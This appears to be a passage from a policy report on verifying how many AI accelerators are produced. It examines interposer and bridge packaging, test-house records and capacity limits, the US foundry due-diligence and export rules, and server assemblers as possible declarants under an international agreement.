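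AMD's Elevated Fanout Bridge (EFB) is similar to Intel's bridge but sits on top of the substrate, according to James, of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights. AMD introduced it in the MI200 accelerators, which have two logic dies and up to eight memory stacks.

### Who makes them

| Product | Connection between dies | Maker | Already a core declarant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S, CoWoS-R, CoWoS-L | Silicon, organic layer, or organic layer with bridges | TSMC | Yes |
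| I-Cube | Silicon interposer | Samsung | Yes |
| EMIB | Bridges inside the substrate | Intel, with substrate makers | Intel yes, substrate makers no |
| EFB | Bridges above the substrate | ASE, SPIL and PTI, for AMD | Yes, as packaging plants |
| Interposers sold to other packagers | Silicon interposer | UMC | No |

TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have to declare their logic fabs and packaging plants anyway. ASE, SPIL and PTI are Taiwanese OSATs. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI210 GPU Accelerator* identifies SPIL as the maker of the bridge package in one of AMD's accelerators. AMD (2026) names ASE and SPIL as partners for a newer, wafer-based version of EFB, and PTI as a partner for a panel-based version. All three would have to file under any agreement that covers every advanced packaging plant, but not under one that names only TSMC's plants.

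The clearest addition is UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that works mostly on older processes. It made the silicon interposers for AMD's Fiji graphics chip in 2015, and ASE packaged the chip. Interposers don't need the newest lithography, so a foundry can make them even if no draft would list it for its logic chips. The firms that supply bridge dies to ASE and SPIL might be added too, since ASE and SPIL mainly package chips and probably buy the bridges from a foundry.

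UMC's declaration would be valuable because a different company packages its interposers, which gives an inspector two separate sets of records. But it would cover few accelerators, because most contain interposers that TSMC both makes and packages.

### How many packages a wafer allows

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for at most 25 interposers of 2,800 mm² each, a size slightly above the largest CoWoS-S type. Fewer fit in practice because square pieces leave gaps at the round edge. Four rows of three, five, five and three squares hold 16 interposers and cover 63% of the wafer. This is close to the usable share of about two-thirds given in *Decisions Ahead for the Next Generation of Advanced Packaging* by Chou (2026), who works for the packaging-services firm Faraday.

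Each package needs one interposer, so the number of interposer wafers limits the number of packages. Suppose a plant declares 10,000 interposer wafers with 16 interposers on each. It could have made at most 160,000 packages. If it declares only 140,000, an inspector can ask what happened to the other 20,000 interposers.

Scrap should explain only some of the shortfall. A Taiwanese opinion article by 黃 (2026), *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積*, cites a TSMC figure of 98% to 99% for CoWoS yield at 5.5 reticles. At 98%, the plant would lose 3,200 packages, leaving 16,800 unexplained. But new designs can have much lower yields. Nvidia lost some early Blackwell packages, reportedly because their parts expanded at different rates and warped, so a plant with a new product could plausibly blame scrap for a large shortfall.

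The declaration also has to state the size of the interposer. A wafer holds about nine square interposers of 5.5 reticles, or roughly 4,600 mm², each. 黃 expects TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 120,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of a further rise of two-thirds. 120,000 wafers could carry 1.9 million of the smaller interposers or 1.1 million of the larger ones. An inspector could therefore learn little about how many accelerators TSMC had made from a monthly wafer total without interposer sizes.

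Even when a declaration includes interposer sizes, a company that makes its own interposers can get around the limit by leaving wafers out. It would have to omit about 63 wafers to hide 1,000 packages. To detect the omission, an inspector would have to count the wafers on the line or compare the declaration with purchases of blank wafers.

Small bridges make the limit much weaker. Intel tested one bridge measuring 3 mm by 18 mm, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). Small rectangles waste little of the wafer, and Converge Digest reports Intel's claim that its bridges use about 90% of it. At that rate, a wafer would yield nearly 1,180 bridges of the tested size. *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (권, 2026) reports that Intel puts 12 bridges in a package 80 mm square and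 20 in one 120 mm square. One wafer would then supply 98 of the smaller packages or 58 of the larger ones. Hiding 1,000 of the smaller packages would require hiding 11 wafers, about a sixth as many as with the silicon interposers above.

Bridge totals are also hard to interpret, because designers put bridges in many products that aren't accelerators. AMD is adopting EFB for its Venice server processors. 권 reports that Intel has shipped more than 150 million products with an earlier version of EMIB or with Foveros, its chip-stacking process. TSMC can use the same bridge design in several products. An inspector would therefore need to know which packages a foundry's bridges went into, as well as how many it made.

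The problem is smaller with CoWoS-L, whose bridges sit inside an organic interposer. Each package still has one interposer, which TSMC builds on a round, wafer-sized carrier. The form would have to include a count of these carriers, because a count of silicon wafers alone would cover the bridges but not the interposers.

### Designs that move or remove a declared part

EMIB-T is the most immediate problem for a list of declared parts, because it has already reached production. At a briefing on 4 December 2026, Intel said it had begun making the first batches of a package about 120 mm square and would make larger volumes in 2027. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Google had booked Intel to package more than three million of its TPU accelerators in 2028. In November, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Microsoft had become the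 first company to commit publicly to EMIB. If Google's reported order goes ahead with EMIB, a declaration of interposers would record none of those three million TPUs.

When a package uses embedded silicon bridges, the substrate plant does part of the packaging work by building the bridges into the substrate. The substrate maker can then declare two useful numbers, the bridges it received and the finished substrates it shipped. The number of substrates shipped still limits the number of packages. The case for including substrate makers is therefore stronger for these packages than for accelerators with an interposer. Declarations from particular plants also matter more. Ibiden is adding substrate capacity for Intel from 2029 (Chiang 2026, *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029*), and some of it will probably go to EMIB.

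A form that covers several designs would also need a common measure of size. Intel describes its new package as nine reticles, while TSMC's figure is 5.5. According to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026), Intel's figure adds up the area of the logic and memory dies, while TSMC's is the area of the interposer. Giving the area of a named part in square millimetres would make the sizes comparable.

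The second change replaces round wafers with rectangular panels. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that TSMC plans packages of 14 reticles or more by 2029. A square 14-reticle interposer would measure about 108 mm on a side, and only two or three would fit on a wafer. Four would fit on a 310 mm panel, the size TSMC is expected to use first in its panel process, CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate). Much larger panels may follow.

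CoPoS is still in equipment trials. Chen (2026), in *Global suppliers race accelerates*, reported in June that TSMC's subsidiary VisEra had installed the first demonstration machines. Forecasts for volume production differ by about two years. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects it in the second half of 2028 (Zafar, 2026, *NVIDIA's Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier*), while DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) considers commercialization unlikely until 2030. The later date seems safer for the largest accelerators, because TSMC's Kevin Zhang expects wafers to keep an advantage in wiring density at first (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*). PTI may use panels sooner, since AMD has already qualified its panel version of EFB. An annex that asked only for wafers would miss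 both processes, but asking for the dimensions and number of all carriers would cover them.

Glass has two easily confused uses in these plans. A glass carrier is a temporary support that the factory removes before it finishes the package, so it doesn't affect a declaration of parts. A glass core stays in the substrate and replaces the usual core of resin and woven glass cloth. It allows finer wiring, and Chou thinks it could reduce or remove the need for a silicon interposer in some designs. Sources disagree about which of these CoPoS will use. 黃 expects a temporary carrier in the first version, while Kuo expects glass between layers of ABF and no interposer. Glass cores for accelerators are still in development. TSMC is reportedly working on them with Ibiden and the display maker Innolux, so a future list of substrate makers may have to include Innolux.

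The last proposal, CoWoP (chip on wafer on platform PCB), keeps the interposer and removes the package substrate. The factory would mount the interposer and its dies directly on the circuit board, whose wiring would have to be almost as fine as a substrate's. Chou estimates that the lines would need to be 15 to 20 micrometres wide and considers CoWoP closer to concept and early demonstrations than to volume production. TrendForce's *CoWoP* (2025) reported that circuit-board makers were sceptical. Nvidia has kept working on it, though, and DIGITIMES's *Nvidia narrows CoWoP PCB partners to three amid advanced packaging crunch* reported in March 2026 that the company had reduced its board partners to three. If CoWoP succeeds, there will be no substrate maker's count for those accelerators, and the board maker's count will be the nearest equivalent.

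EMIB therefore removes the interposer and CoWoP removes the substrate. An annex that lists only one of these parts could omit a whole product line within a few years. Listing both would leave at least one part to count in either case. Interposers are unlikely to disappear soon. *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs* (Liang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's prototype for optical connections after 2028 still puts the compute chips on a silicon interposer.

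### Defining the duty by part or by function

The simplest way to define the duty is by part, so that every maker of interposers must declare them. A firm can tell at once whether the duty applies, and an inspector can check by looking at the product. But a duty limited to "silicon interposers" is too narrow, because it leaves out the organic layer in CoWoS-R and the bridges in EMIB. Extending it to any "interposer or bridge" includes both but is too broad, because it also covers AMD's server processors and Nvidia's GB10, a desktop chip with no high-bandwidth memory. The GB10 uses CoWoS-R to join two logic dies, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis*.

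A duty could instead depend on what a plant does. It might apply to any plant that joins a logic die to high-bandwidth memory, or that makes or embeds the wiring between them. This would cover all three CoWoS versions, EMIB and panel processes, as well as the substrate maker that embeds Intel's bridges. It would leave out the GB10 and the Venice processors. It would treat memory connected through an organic layer the same as memory connected through silicon. Ahmad and colleagues report that Marvell showed the first and Samsung the second at the 2026 ECTC packaging conference.

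Its main weakness is that the supplier has to know what the part is for. A packaging plant knows, and a substrate maker can usually tell from the drawing, but a foundry that makes only bridges may not know. For now, it can make a good guess from the layout of the contacts, which an industry standard fixes for high-bandwidth memory. Custom memory will make this harder. Marvell's version connects to the logic die differently, and Nvidia has announced custom memory for its coming Feynman accelerators. The customer would have to tell the foundry the bridge's purpose or file that part of the declaration itself.

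A definition based on carrying signals between logic and memory would also leave out most substrate makers, because the substrate in a CoWoS package doesn't carry those signals. To get their counts, an agreement would need a second definition, such as any part that connects a package of logic and high-bandwidth memory to the rest of the server. This second definition would cover the board maker if CoWoP removed the substrate. Neither definition would cover Cerebras's wafer-sized accelerator, which keeps its working memory on the logic silicon and has no high-bandwidth memory.

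The two approaches work better together. The agreement could define the duty by a part's function and attach a list of the parts that currently perform that function, with the unit firms must use to count each. Most firms would only need the list, but a firm with a new design would have to declare it from the first shipment, even if the list was not updated for another year.

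## Final test houses

Test houses are the only outer firms that a government has already asked to vouch for advanced chips, under a US export rule of January 2025. A list of parts would leave them out, however, because testing adds no parts.

### Four kinds of test

King Yuan Electronics, or KYEC, is a Taiwanese company that tests chips for Nvidia and others. It offers wafer probe, final test, burn-in and system-level test.

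At wafer probe, or wafer test, a machine presses thousands of fine needles onto the contacts of each die before the wafer is cut. It checks for short circuits, measures leakage current, and sends test signals through the logic to find circuits that produce wrong outputs. This keeps faulty dies out of packages that contain expensive memory. The needles can carry only limited current, so a large die rarely runs at full power until it is packaged.

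In final test, a robot called a handler loads the packaged chip into a socket. The tester repeats many of the earlier checks, now with the memory attached, and measures how much power the chip needs to reach its intended speed. Burn-in runs chips hot and at a raised voltage for hours, so that weak ones fail in the factory instead of in a data centre. In system-level test, the chip runs real software on a board much like the one it will be used on, which can expose faults that the tester's signal patterns miss.

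Test firms seldom publish their test times. The times in the table are rough ranges for large processors.

| Test | State of the chip | What the machine measures | Rough time per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Die on the wafer | Shorts, leakage, faulty circuits | Seconds to several minutes |
| Final test | Packaged chip | Faulty circuits, memory links, speed, power | Several minutes to half an hour |
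| Burn-in | Packaged chip | Failures under heat and raised voltage | Hours, sometimes a day or more |
| System-level test | Packaged chip on a working board | Errors while running software | Tens of minutes to several hours |

The chip's designer decides which tests to buy and how long they last. Tests have been getting longer. The Taipei Times (2024) linked KYEC's purchases of new equipment to Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the longer final tests that complex designs need. According to TVBS, the power of AI chips is rising from roughly 3 kilowatts to as much as 8, which lengthens tests further and has made test capacity a separate bottleneck.

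### The record for each chip

At wafer test, the machine saves a map of every die's position and result. Many manufacturers also write an identifier into the die at this stage by burning out microscopic fuses. The identifier typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. Anyone with the right equipment can read it, even if somebody has ground the markings off the package.

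Testers commonly save results in STDF, a standard file format that the American tester maker Teradyne developed. The file identifies the lot, the test program and the tester. Each chip has its own entry with a pass or fail result, a category number called a bin, and usually the test time. The entry can also include the chip's identifier and measured values if the test program supplies them.

The bin determines which product the chip can become. For accelerators, this depends less on clock speed than on how many processing blocks work and how much power they draw. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 blocks. The main server version uses 132, and a version on a plug-in card uses 114. A die with 20 faulty blocks therefore fails as the server version but may pass as the plug-in card version.

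A rejected chip has missed the specification of every product on the designer's list, but it may still compute. A buyer outside the agreement might want a chip with 100 working blocks. The declaration should therefore list each reject's identifier and destination, or the rejects become an unrecorded stock of slower accelerators.

A final test house should declare the number of chips it tested, not the number of test runs. If a plant tests 100,000 chips once hot and once cold, and repeats one test on 5% of them, its files will contain 205,000 entries. An inspector who added up the passes would get about twice the true number of accelerators. Counting each chip's identifier once avoids this.

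Some test houses already submit to outside audits. IECQ (2026), an international certification system for electronic components, has certified KYEC's site in Zhunan as an independent testing laboratory until February 2029. The certificate covers reliability testing of packages and modules. It gives an inspector some assurance about KYEC's methods, but not about how many accelerators the site passed.

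### Test firms and tester makers

TVBS ranks KYEC second in the world among firms that only test chips, with revenue of about $1.1 billion in 2025. Its main test sites in Taiwan are in Zhunan, Toufen and Tongluo, according to t.media, and it has opened a plant in Singapore.

KYEC also plans a US plant, which Wang's *KYEC approves US$1.4 billion US plant to expand chip testing capacity* (2026) calls the company's largest overseas expansion. A Taiwanese news report by 黃 (2026), *輝達預付資金助美國擴產！京元電簽測試產能合作協議 同步取消3億美元背書保證*, describes how Nvidia will help pay for US capacity. Nvidia pays in advance, and KYEC builds the capacity and reserves an agreed part of it for Nvidia. KYEC then deducts Nvidia's test fees from the prepayment until it is used up. In November, Wang's *Semiconductor testing company KYEC keeps US AI chip testing plant on track* (2026) reported that the Texas site remained on schedule.

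KYEC announced the prepayment without giving its amount, the size of the plant or the starting date. A production declaration would require at least the size and starting date. Test houses therefore have the same need for confidentiality as substrate makers.

The largest OSATs, ASE (which owns SPIL) and Amkor of the United States, also test the chips they package. Powertech (PTI), Sigurd and Ardentec are smaller Taiwanese firms. DIGITIMES's *Marvell、NVIDIA訂單在握 封測大廠日月光、京元電迎結構性成長* (2026) reports that foundries short of packaging capacity have been releasing orders to OSATs, which spreads accelerators over more sites. China has its own test industry, and Li (2026) writes in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* that the country's bottleneck has shifted to advanced packaging and testing. An annex that named only the firms Nvidia uses would miss Chinese chips,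 which foreign inspectors know least about.

Far fewer companies make testers than use them. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne supply most of the machines that can test a large processor, although Chinese makers are trying to catch up. A list of their deliveries would help inspectors find undeclared test floors. Inspectors would learn little from it about accelerators, because the same tester can check phone processors and AI chips on the same day.

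The two jobs need different load boards, the circuit boards that connect a tester to the socket for one particular chip design. Counting load boards by part number would therefore give a closer estimate of capacity for a given accelerator than counting testers. Inspectors would need to see the boards as well as the list. In January 2026, DIGITIMES reported that KYEC had recovered over 80% of the load boards and other equipment taken in a theft that allegedly involved one of its engineers. A stolen board would let the owner of another tester do the same work elsewhere, but only with the matching test program and the right chips.

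### How testers and test time limit output

A test floor can process only so many chips in a month:

chips tested = machines × working hours × chips tested at once ÷ hours per chip

Suppose a plant has 100 testers, each working 612 hours a month, which is 85% of a 30-day month. Each tester handles two chips at once, and a test takes 15 minutes (0.25 hours). The plant can test 100 × 612 × 2 ÷ 0.25 = 489,600 chips a month. If a new design needs 30 minutes, the limit falls to 244,800. Repeated tests and a second test at another temperature lower it further because they take up tester hours.

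The other stages also limit output. If system-level test takes two hours and each station holds one chip, the plant needs 1,600 stations to keep up with 489,600 chips a month. With 1,000 stations, it can finish at most 306,000, however many testers it has. A useful capacity declaration would therefore include the four figures in the formula for each stage and list which chips skip a stage.

The limit is good at exposing large lies but poor at exposing small ones. A firm that declares ten testers can't have tested 500,000 accelerators at 15 minutes each. But in the example, testing 10,000 undeclared chips would take 1,250 machine-hours, about what two of the 100 testers provide in a month. Ordinary repairs and trial runs could account for that much time. A plant could also test 11% more chips in the same time by cutting a 15-minute test to 13.5 minutes.

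The test files are a better source because inspectors can add up the times in them and compare the total with how long each tester was running. If a tester was on for 600 hours but has files for only 400, the plant should have to explain the gap. The comparison works only if the plant can't delete files or run a tester without saving them, so inspectors would want each tester to send sealed copies to a computer that the plant doesn't control.

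### What a test house knows and doesn't know

KYEC tests packages it receives from TSMC, so it knows how many worked, how many fell into each bin, how much power they drew and where it sent them next. TSMC knows how many packages it sent but doesn't automatically know how many worked.

Test results usually belong to the chip designer, which also writes or approves the test program. A test house may see that 70,000 chips went into bin 1 and 20,000 into bin 3 without knowing the name or speed of either product. The test house can truthfully declare these counts, but the designer would have to tell the inspecting body what each bin means. Contracts that bar test houses from disclosing results would need an exception for the declaration.

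A test house knows even less about demand and use. Wang's *KYEC warns AI demand is amplifying semiconductor supply-chain risks* (2026) reports that KYEC's president, Gauss Chang, warned in November 2026 that demand becomes distorted as it passes through the supply chain and that actual end-market demand is hard to assess. As with substrates, a declaration should therefore ask for the delivery address, often that of a server assembler or a warehouse, not the end user.

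Many accelerators never reach an independent test house. Foundries such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung can test their own chips, and ASE and Amkor can package and test in the same building. A company that does both can hide a batch by leaving it out of both sets of records. Adding test houses to the list of declarants provides no independent check on these chips. Requiring test figures from the packaging plant would still help, because faking test files takes more work than faking a total.

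A maker could also skip final test, though this would be expensive for a commercial seller. If 92% of packaged chips work and an assembler solders eight untested ones onto a board, the chance that all eight work is 0.92 to the eighth power, or about 51%, so about half the boards would need repair. Chang told SEMI, the industry's trade association, that testing used to be a supporting function and is now critical, and he linked this to the high price of a single AI chip. A secret programme could accept the repairs, or it could plug each chip into a spare server board and run software on it for an hour, a crude system-level test that needs no tester from Advantest or Teradyne. Declarations from test houses therefore cover ordinary trade much better than they cover a determined state's secret programme.

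### The US foundry due diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency for export controls, set out its approach in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Before this rule, foundries had to treat an order as suspicious if the product would have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The bureau had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still reach the controlled level of performance. A customer could also order a smaller die and have an OSAT build it into a more powerful package, and contracts could bar the foundry from examining the design file. An intermediary had already obtained dies from TSMC that went to Huawei.

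The rule therefore shifts the burden of proof to foundries and OSATs. When one of them wants to export or transfer a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, or with non-planar transistors (the three-dimensional kind that all leading processes use), it must presume that the chip is for data centres and belongs to 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled class of AI chips. Unless the company can overcome this presumption, it must meet every licence requirement for that class. The presumption doesn't apply to other kinds of company, such as server assemblers.

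A chip belongs to the class if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,800. This is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. An H100 scores about 15,800. Chips that score at least 1,600 also qualify if they have enough performance per square millimetre of advanced logic.

There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

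| Who vouches for the chip | Condition | What the statement must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The bureau has approved the designer, or it qualifies as "authorized" | The chip's performance is below the controlled class |
| Foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
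| OSAT | It is on the approved list and packages the chip | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028.

The foundry or OSAT estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. If the process fits 140 million, a die of 120 mm² counts as 16.8 billion transistors, well below the limit, but two of them in one package count as 33.6 billion and exceed it. The estimate can be well above the true number, so in close cases the company may estimate from the design file instead. The rule relies on whoever does the packaging because the foundry that made the dies may not know that they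 will be packaged together.

The original list of approved designers has 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and must not have a parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. It must also agree to give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passes on to the bureau.

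### The 24 approved firms

The bureau drew up the OSAT list by looking for firms outside Macau and the embargoed countries that already worked on advanced logic chips, then vetting each one. The 24 firms it chose include ASE, Amkor, Powertech, TSMC, Intel and Samsung, as well as Shinko, the Japanese substrate maker. Others are mainly or entirely test houses, including Ardentec, Doosan Tesna of South Korea and KESM of Malaysia.

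KYEC isn't on the Bureau of Industry and Security's list, although it tests accelerators for the most important designer. The rule doesn't explain the omission. The bureau's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) had the same 24 names on 14 June 2025, and the bureau's April 2026 amendment added none.

KYEC's omission from the list probably makes little difference to its work for Nvidia, because Nvidia is an approved designer and can vouch for its own less powerful chips. Being listed would not help a pure test house much anyway, because firms on that list can vouch only for chips they package, and a pure test house packages none.

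New applicants must describe their owners, the advanced chips they expect to handle and how they will keep records, and must agree to let US officials review their sites. So there is a precedent for packaging and test firms accepting inspection by a foreign government in return for easier trade. An international agreement could offer a similar bargain, but it couldn't copy the list. The bureau excludes firms headquartered in China because Beijing might press them to give false information, whereas a production declaration would have to include the firms that one side distrusts, because that side most wants to see their figures.

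According to TrendForce's *U.S. Whitelist Shake-up Spurs China’s Order Shift, Boosts Taiwan’s OSATs* (2025), Chinese designers quickly moved orders to ASE and Powertech. As a result, firms the bureau had vetted handled more chips. The shift also gave Chinese OSATs a commercial reason to want a way around the rule, and gave Chinese designers a reason to use a fully domestic supply chain as soon as one is good enough.

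### Why the foundries file the reports

The rule requires regular reports from foundries, not from the 24 firms. Foundries report every quarter on the controlled or presumptively controlled chips they make for authorized designers. Each report lists the designer, the products and the quantity sold. It also includes a customer questionnaire, with questions such as whether the customer has a website, whether the order is too large for a company of its size, and whether the final destination is a freight forwarder.

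The Bureau of Industry and Security says that only a small number of foundries can make these chips, and that they can help verify the much larger groups of designers and OSATs they work with. Reporting through the foundries keeps the burden low, and the rule's new requests and reports add an estimated 385 hours of paperwork. This is the best official argument for a short list of declarants. A foundry already has to know its customer, and one report from TSMC can replace dozens from smaller firms.

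The argument is weaker for a production count. The bureau wanted to catch customers who lie about a design, and a foundry deals with those customers directly. It was not trying to count working accelerators. The quarterly reports leave out chips for approved designers, so Nvidia's and AMD's entire output is missing. They also record what the foundry sold, which may include dies that later fail in packaging or final test.

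### Industry's objections and the later deadline

The rule lets firms that only test chips apply for the approved list. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, objected that only the firm doing the packaging can confirm the transistor count. Among other changes, it asked the bureau to admit only designers and packaging firms.

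The association is right about final test, because the tester reads electrical signals at the contacts of a closed package and can't measure the dies inside. A firm that does wafer test handles the bare die and can measure its area, but it doesn't know what else will go into the package. In a production declaration, test houses should therefore report results and identifiers, and the packaging plant should report the contents of the package.

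The association's second objection is about timing. When neither an approved nor an authorized designer can vouch for a chip, the foundry needs the OSAT's statement before it ships the wafer. At that point the OSAT has only a plan for the package, which a dishonest customer could later change. The association therefore wanted to drop the statement for shipments to approved OSATs, but requiring a second statement after packaging would address the same problem while keeping the first. Declarations of output avoid the problem because firms file them after the work is done.

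Most of the other requests were for exemptions. The association wanted to exclude chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, prototypes that share a wafer with other designs, and chips a foundry makes to check its own process. It also asked the bureau not to count "dummy" transistors, which exist only to keep the surface of the wafer even. An international declaration would need similar exemptions, or test houses would spend much of their effort reporting prototypes.

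The authorized status for designers was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer could keep it only by applying for full approval, and then only for 180 days. Days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. The bureau said that both sides needed more time, designers to apply and the bureau to process the applications. It expected about 20 more designers to be approved. If a well-staffed agency needs almost two years to vet a few dozen firms under its own law, an international body should expect a slow start with test houses in a dozen countries.

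The AI Diffusion rule, a separate rule of January 2025, created the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it since, but has not formally removed it from the regulations. The presumption therefore probably matters most today for shipments to China and other countries that older controls already covered.

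### Independent tests of chips for China

US rules require third-party testing for one kind of sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case licences for exports to China and Macau of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The chips must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A qualified laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

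The laboratory checks four figures against the licence application: total processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of the chip's connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in the package. None may be higher than the exporter stated. The laboratory may test a representative sample from each batch rather than every chip, and the rule sets no sample size. If 5% of a batch were more powerful than declared, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of those chips about 64% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 95% of the time.

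A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China or another embargoed country may control it. It can't own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its fee. These conditions would probably disqualify many of the most experienced firms. ASE and KYEC have their headquarters in Taiwan. KYEC's US subsidiary might meet the nationality conditions, but Nvidia is paying in advance for its capacity, and the bureau says laboratories must be free of ties to manufacturers. Amkor is American, but it would have the same difficulty with any chip it had packaged.

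An agreement could use this arrangement to check what a chip can do, since independently retesting a small sample is much cheaper than watching a whole test floor. The agreement would still need a count of chips, because a sample can't reveal chips outside the batch. The rule also caps a product's sales to China at half the computing power that its maker has shipped to US customers, and the exporter supplies the figures for that cap.

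## Board, server and rack assemblers

Packaging plants and test houses usually ship accelerators to another factory, so the firms that build them into servers are the first in the chain that can link a particular chip to a particular machine and street address. An inspecting body needs that information to find the chip later. But there are far more server assemblers than packaging plants, and most of the large smuggling cases of the past two years involved servers that had already left the factory.

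### From packaged chip to working rack

Server makers number the stages of production from L1, a single metal or plastic part, to L12, several racks running together. They use the lower numbers loosely, but L10 generally means a complete, tested server and L11 a complete, tested rack.

| Stage | What the factory does | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator board | Mounts accelerators on a circuit board with the parts that supply their power | L7 or L8 for Nvidia's GB200 |
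| Compute tray | Adds processors, memory, network adapters and cooling in a thin drawer that depends on the rack for power | L10 |
| Server | Adds similar parts in a box that can work alone | L10 |
| Rack | Connects trays or servers to switches, power and coolant | L11 |
| Rack test | Runs the whole rack under heavy load and replaces whatever fails | L11 |

A typical stand-alone AI server has eight accelerators on one large board. Nvidia sells that board complete, and many brands build their own servers around it. In a GB200 rack, each board has two accelerators and a general-purpose processor, each tray has two boards, and the rack has 18 trays, which makes 72 accelerators. Nvidia also sells versions of the H100 and H200 as plug-in cards. A distributor can sell these one at a time, and the buyer can fit them into any suitable server, so they need not pass through a server factory.

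A rack with 72 accelerators draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so a factory's power supply and cooling limit how many racks it can test at once. If a plant has ten test positions and each rack stays for two days, it can test 150 racks a month, or 10,800 accelerators. Inspectors could compare the declared number of positions with the capacity of the building's power connection. However, a plant could still ship untested racks and leave the testing to the data centre.

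### Who builds which systems

Large cloud companies often buy directly from contract manufacturers. Most other customers buy from brands such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, and contract manufacturers build many of the brands' machines too. The table lists some large assemblers, their best-known roles and a few of their locations.

| Assembler | Part in AI systems | Some locations |
|---|---|---|
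| Foxconn | Nvidia boards, trays and racks | Taiwan, Mexico, Texas |
| Quanta | Nvidia servers and racks for cloud companies; servers for Google | Taiwan, California, Tennessee, Thailand |
| Wistron | Nvidia boards; servers for Dell and other brands | Taiwan, Mexico, Texas |
| Wiwynn, a Wistron subsidiary | Servers for Amazon's Trainium accelerators | Taiwan, Malaysia, Mexico |
| Celestica | Servers for Google's TPU accelerators | Thailand, Malaysia, United States |
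| Sanmina | AMD racks, in plants that AMD acquired with ZT Systems and sold to Sanmina in 2025 | United States, Netherlands |

These roles change with each generation of hardware, and several companies' hardware changed generation at once in 2026. Lee's *New GPU and ASIC platforms to drive stronger server shipments in 2H26* (2026) describes Nvidia's Vera Rubin, AMD's Helios, Amazon's Trainium 3 and Google's TPU as moving into mass production. Plants are also taking on more stages. Wistron's technology chief, David Shen, says in the Taipei Times' *AI boom pushes server makers beyond traditional assembly role* (2026) that server makers now have to integrate cooling, power distribution and even advanced chip packaging. A declaration should therefore list the stages each site performs rather than rely on the firm's usual role.

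Foxconn, the largest AI server maker, estimated in 2025 that it had about 40% of the market. *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company now hopes to reach half within a few years and that its capacity is booked through 2028. Wistron's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was NT$2.05 trillion (about $63 billion), which *Wistron sees AI server growth accelerate in August* (Lee, 2026) reports was 88% higher than a year earlier. Wistron also has new orders from HPE, Lenovo and Oracle.

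Revenue is a poor measure of how many accelerators a firm handles. An assembler that buys accelerators and resells them inside a server counts their full price as revenue, while one that mounts accelerators supplied by its customer counts only a fee. Unit figures are also a poor measure, because "AI server" has no fixed definition. I-Connect007 reports that Gartner forecasts 3.7 million AI servers for 2026, out of 14 million servers of all kinds. Some of those AI servers have one modest accelerator, and others have eight of the most powerful.

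Many firms beyond the largest few assemble AI hardware. NVIDIA names 29 companies as builders or partners in full production of Vera Rubin systems. About ten of them mainly sell storage or software, which leaves roughly 19 that build machines, including Dell, HPE, Supermicro, ASUS, Gigabyte, Inventec and Pegatron. NVIDIA also counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the supply chain, but fewer of them handle accelerators, because the total includes suppliers of parts such as cables and pumps. The named builders don't include the small integrators that buy boards or bare servers and finish them for local customers, or Huawei, which puts its own Ascend accelerators into its own servers.

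### Does Nvidia supply finished trays?

In late 2025, the bank J.P. Morgan expected Nvidia to start shipping finished compute trays to its partners with the Vera Rubin generation. Each tray would arrive at L10, with processors, accelerators and cooling installed. For GB200, Nvidia had supplied partners with a partly finished board. Tom's Hardware called the information unofficial. When an analyst asked Wistron about the change on an earnings call that November, the company said, according to TrendForce, that it continued to handle the work and that the effect on its business would be small and generally positive.

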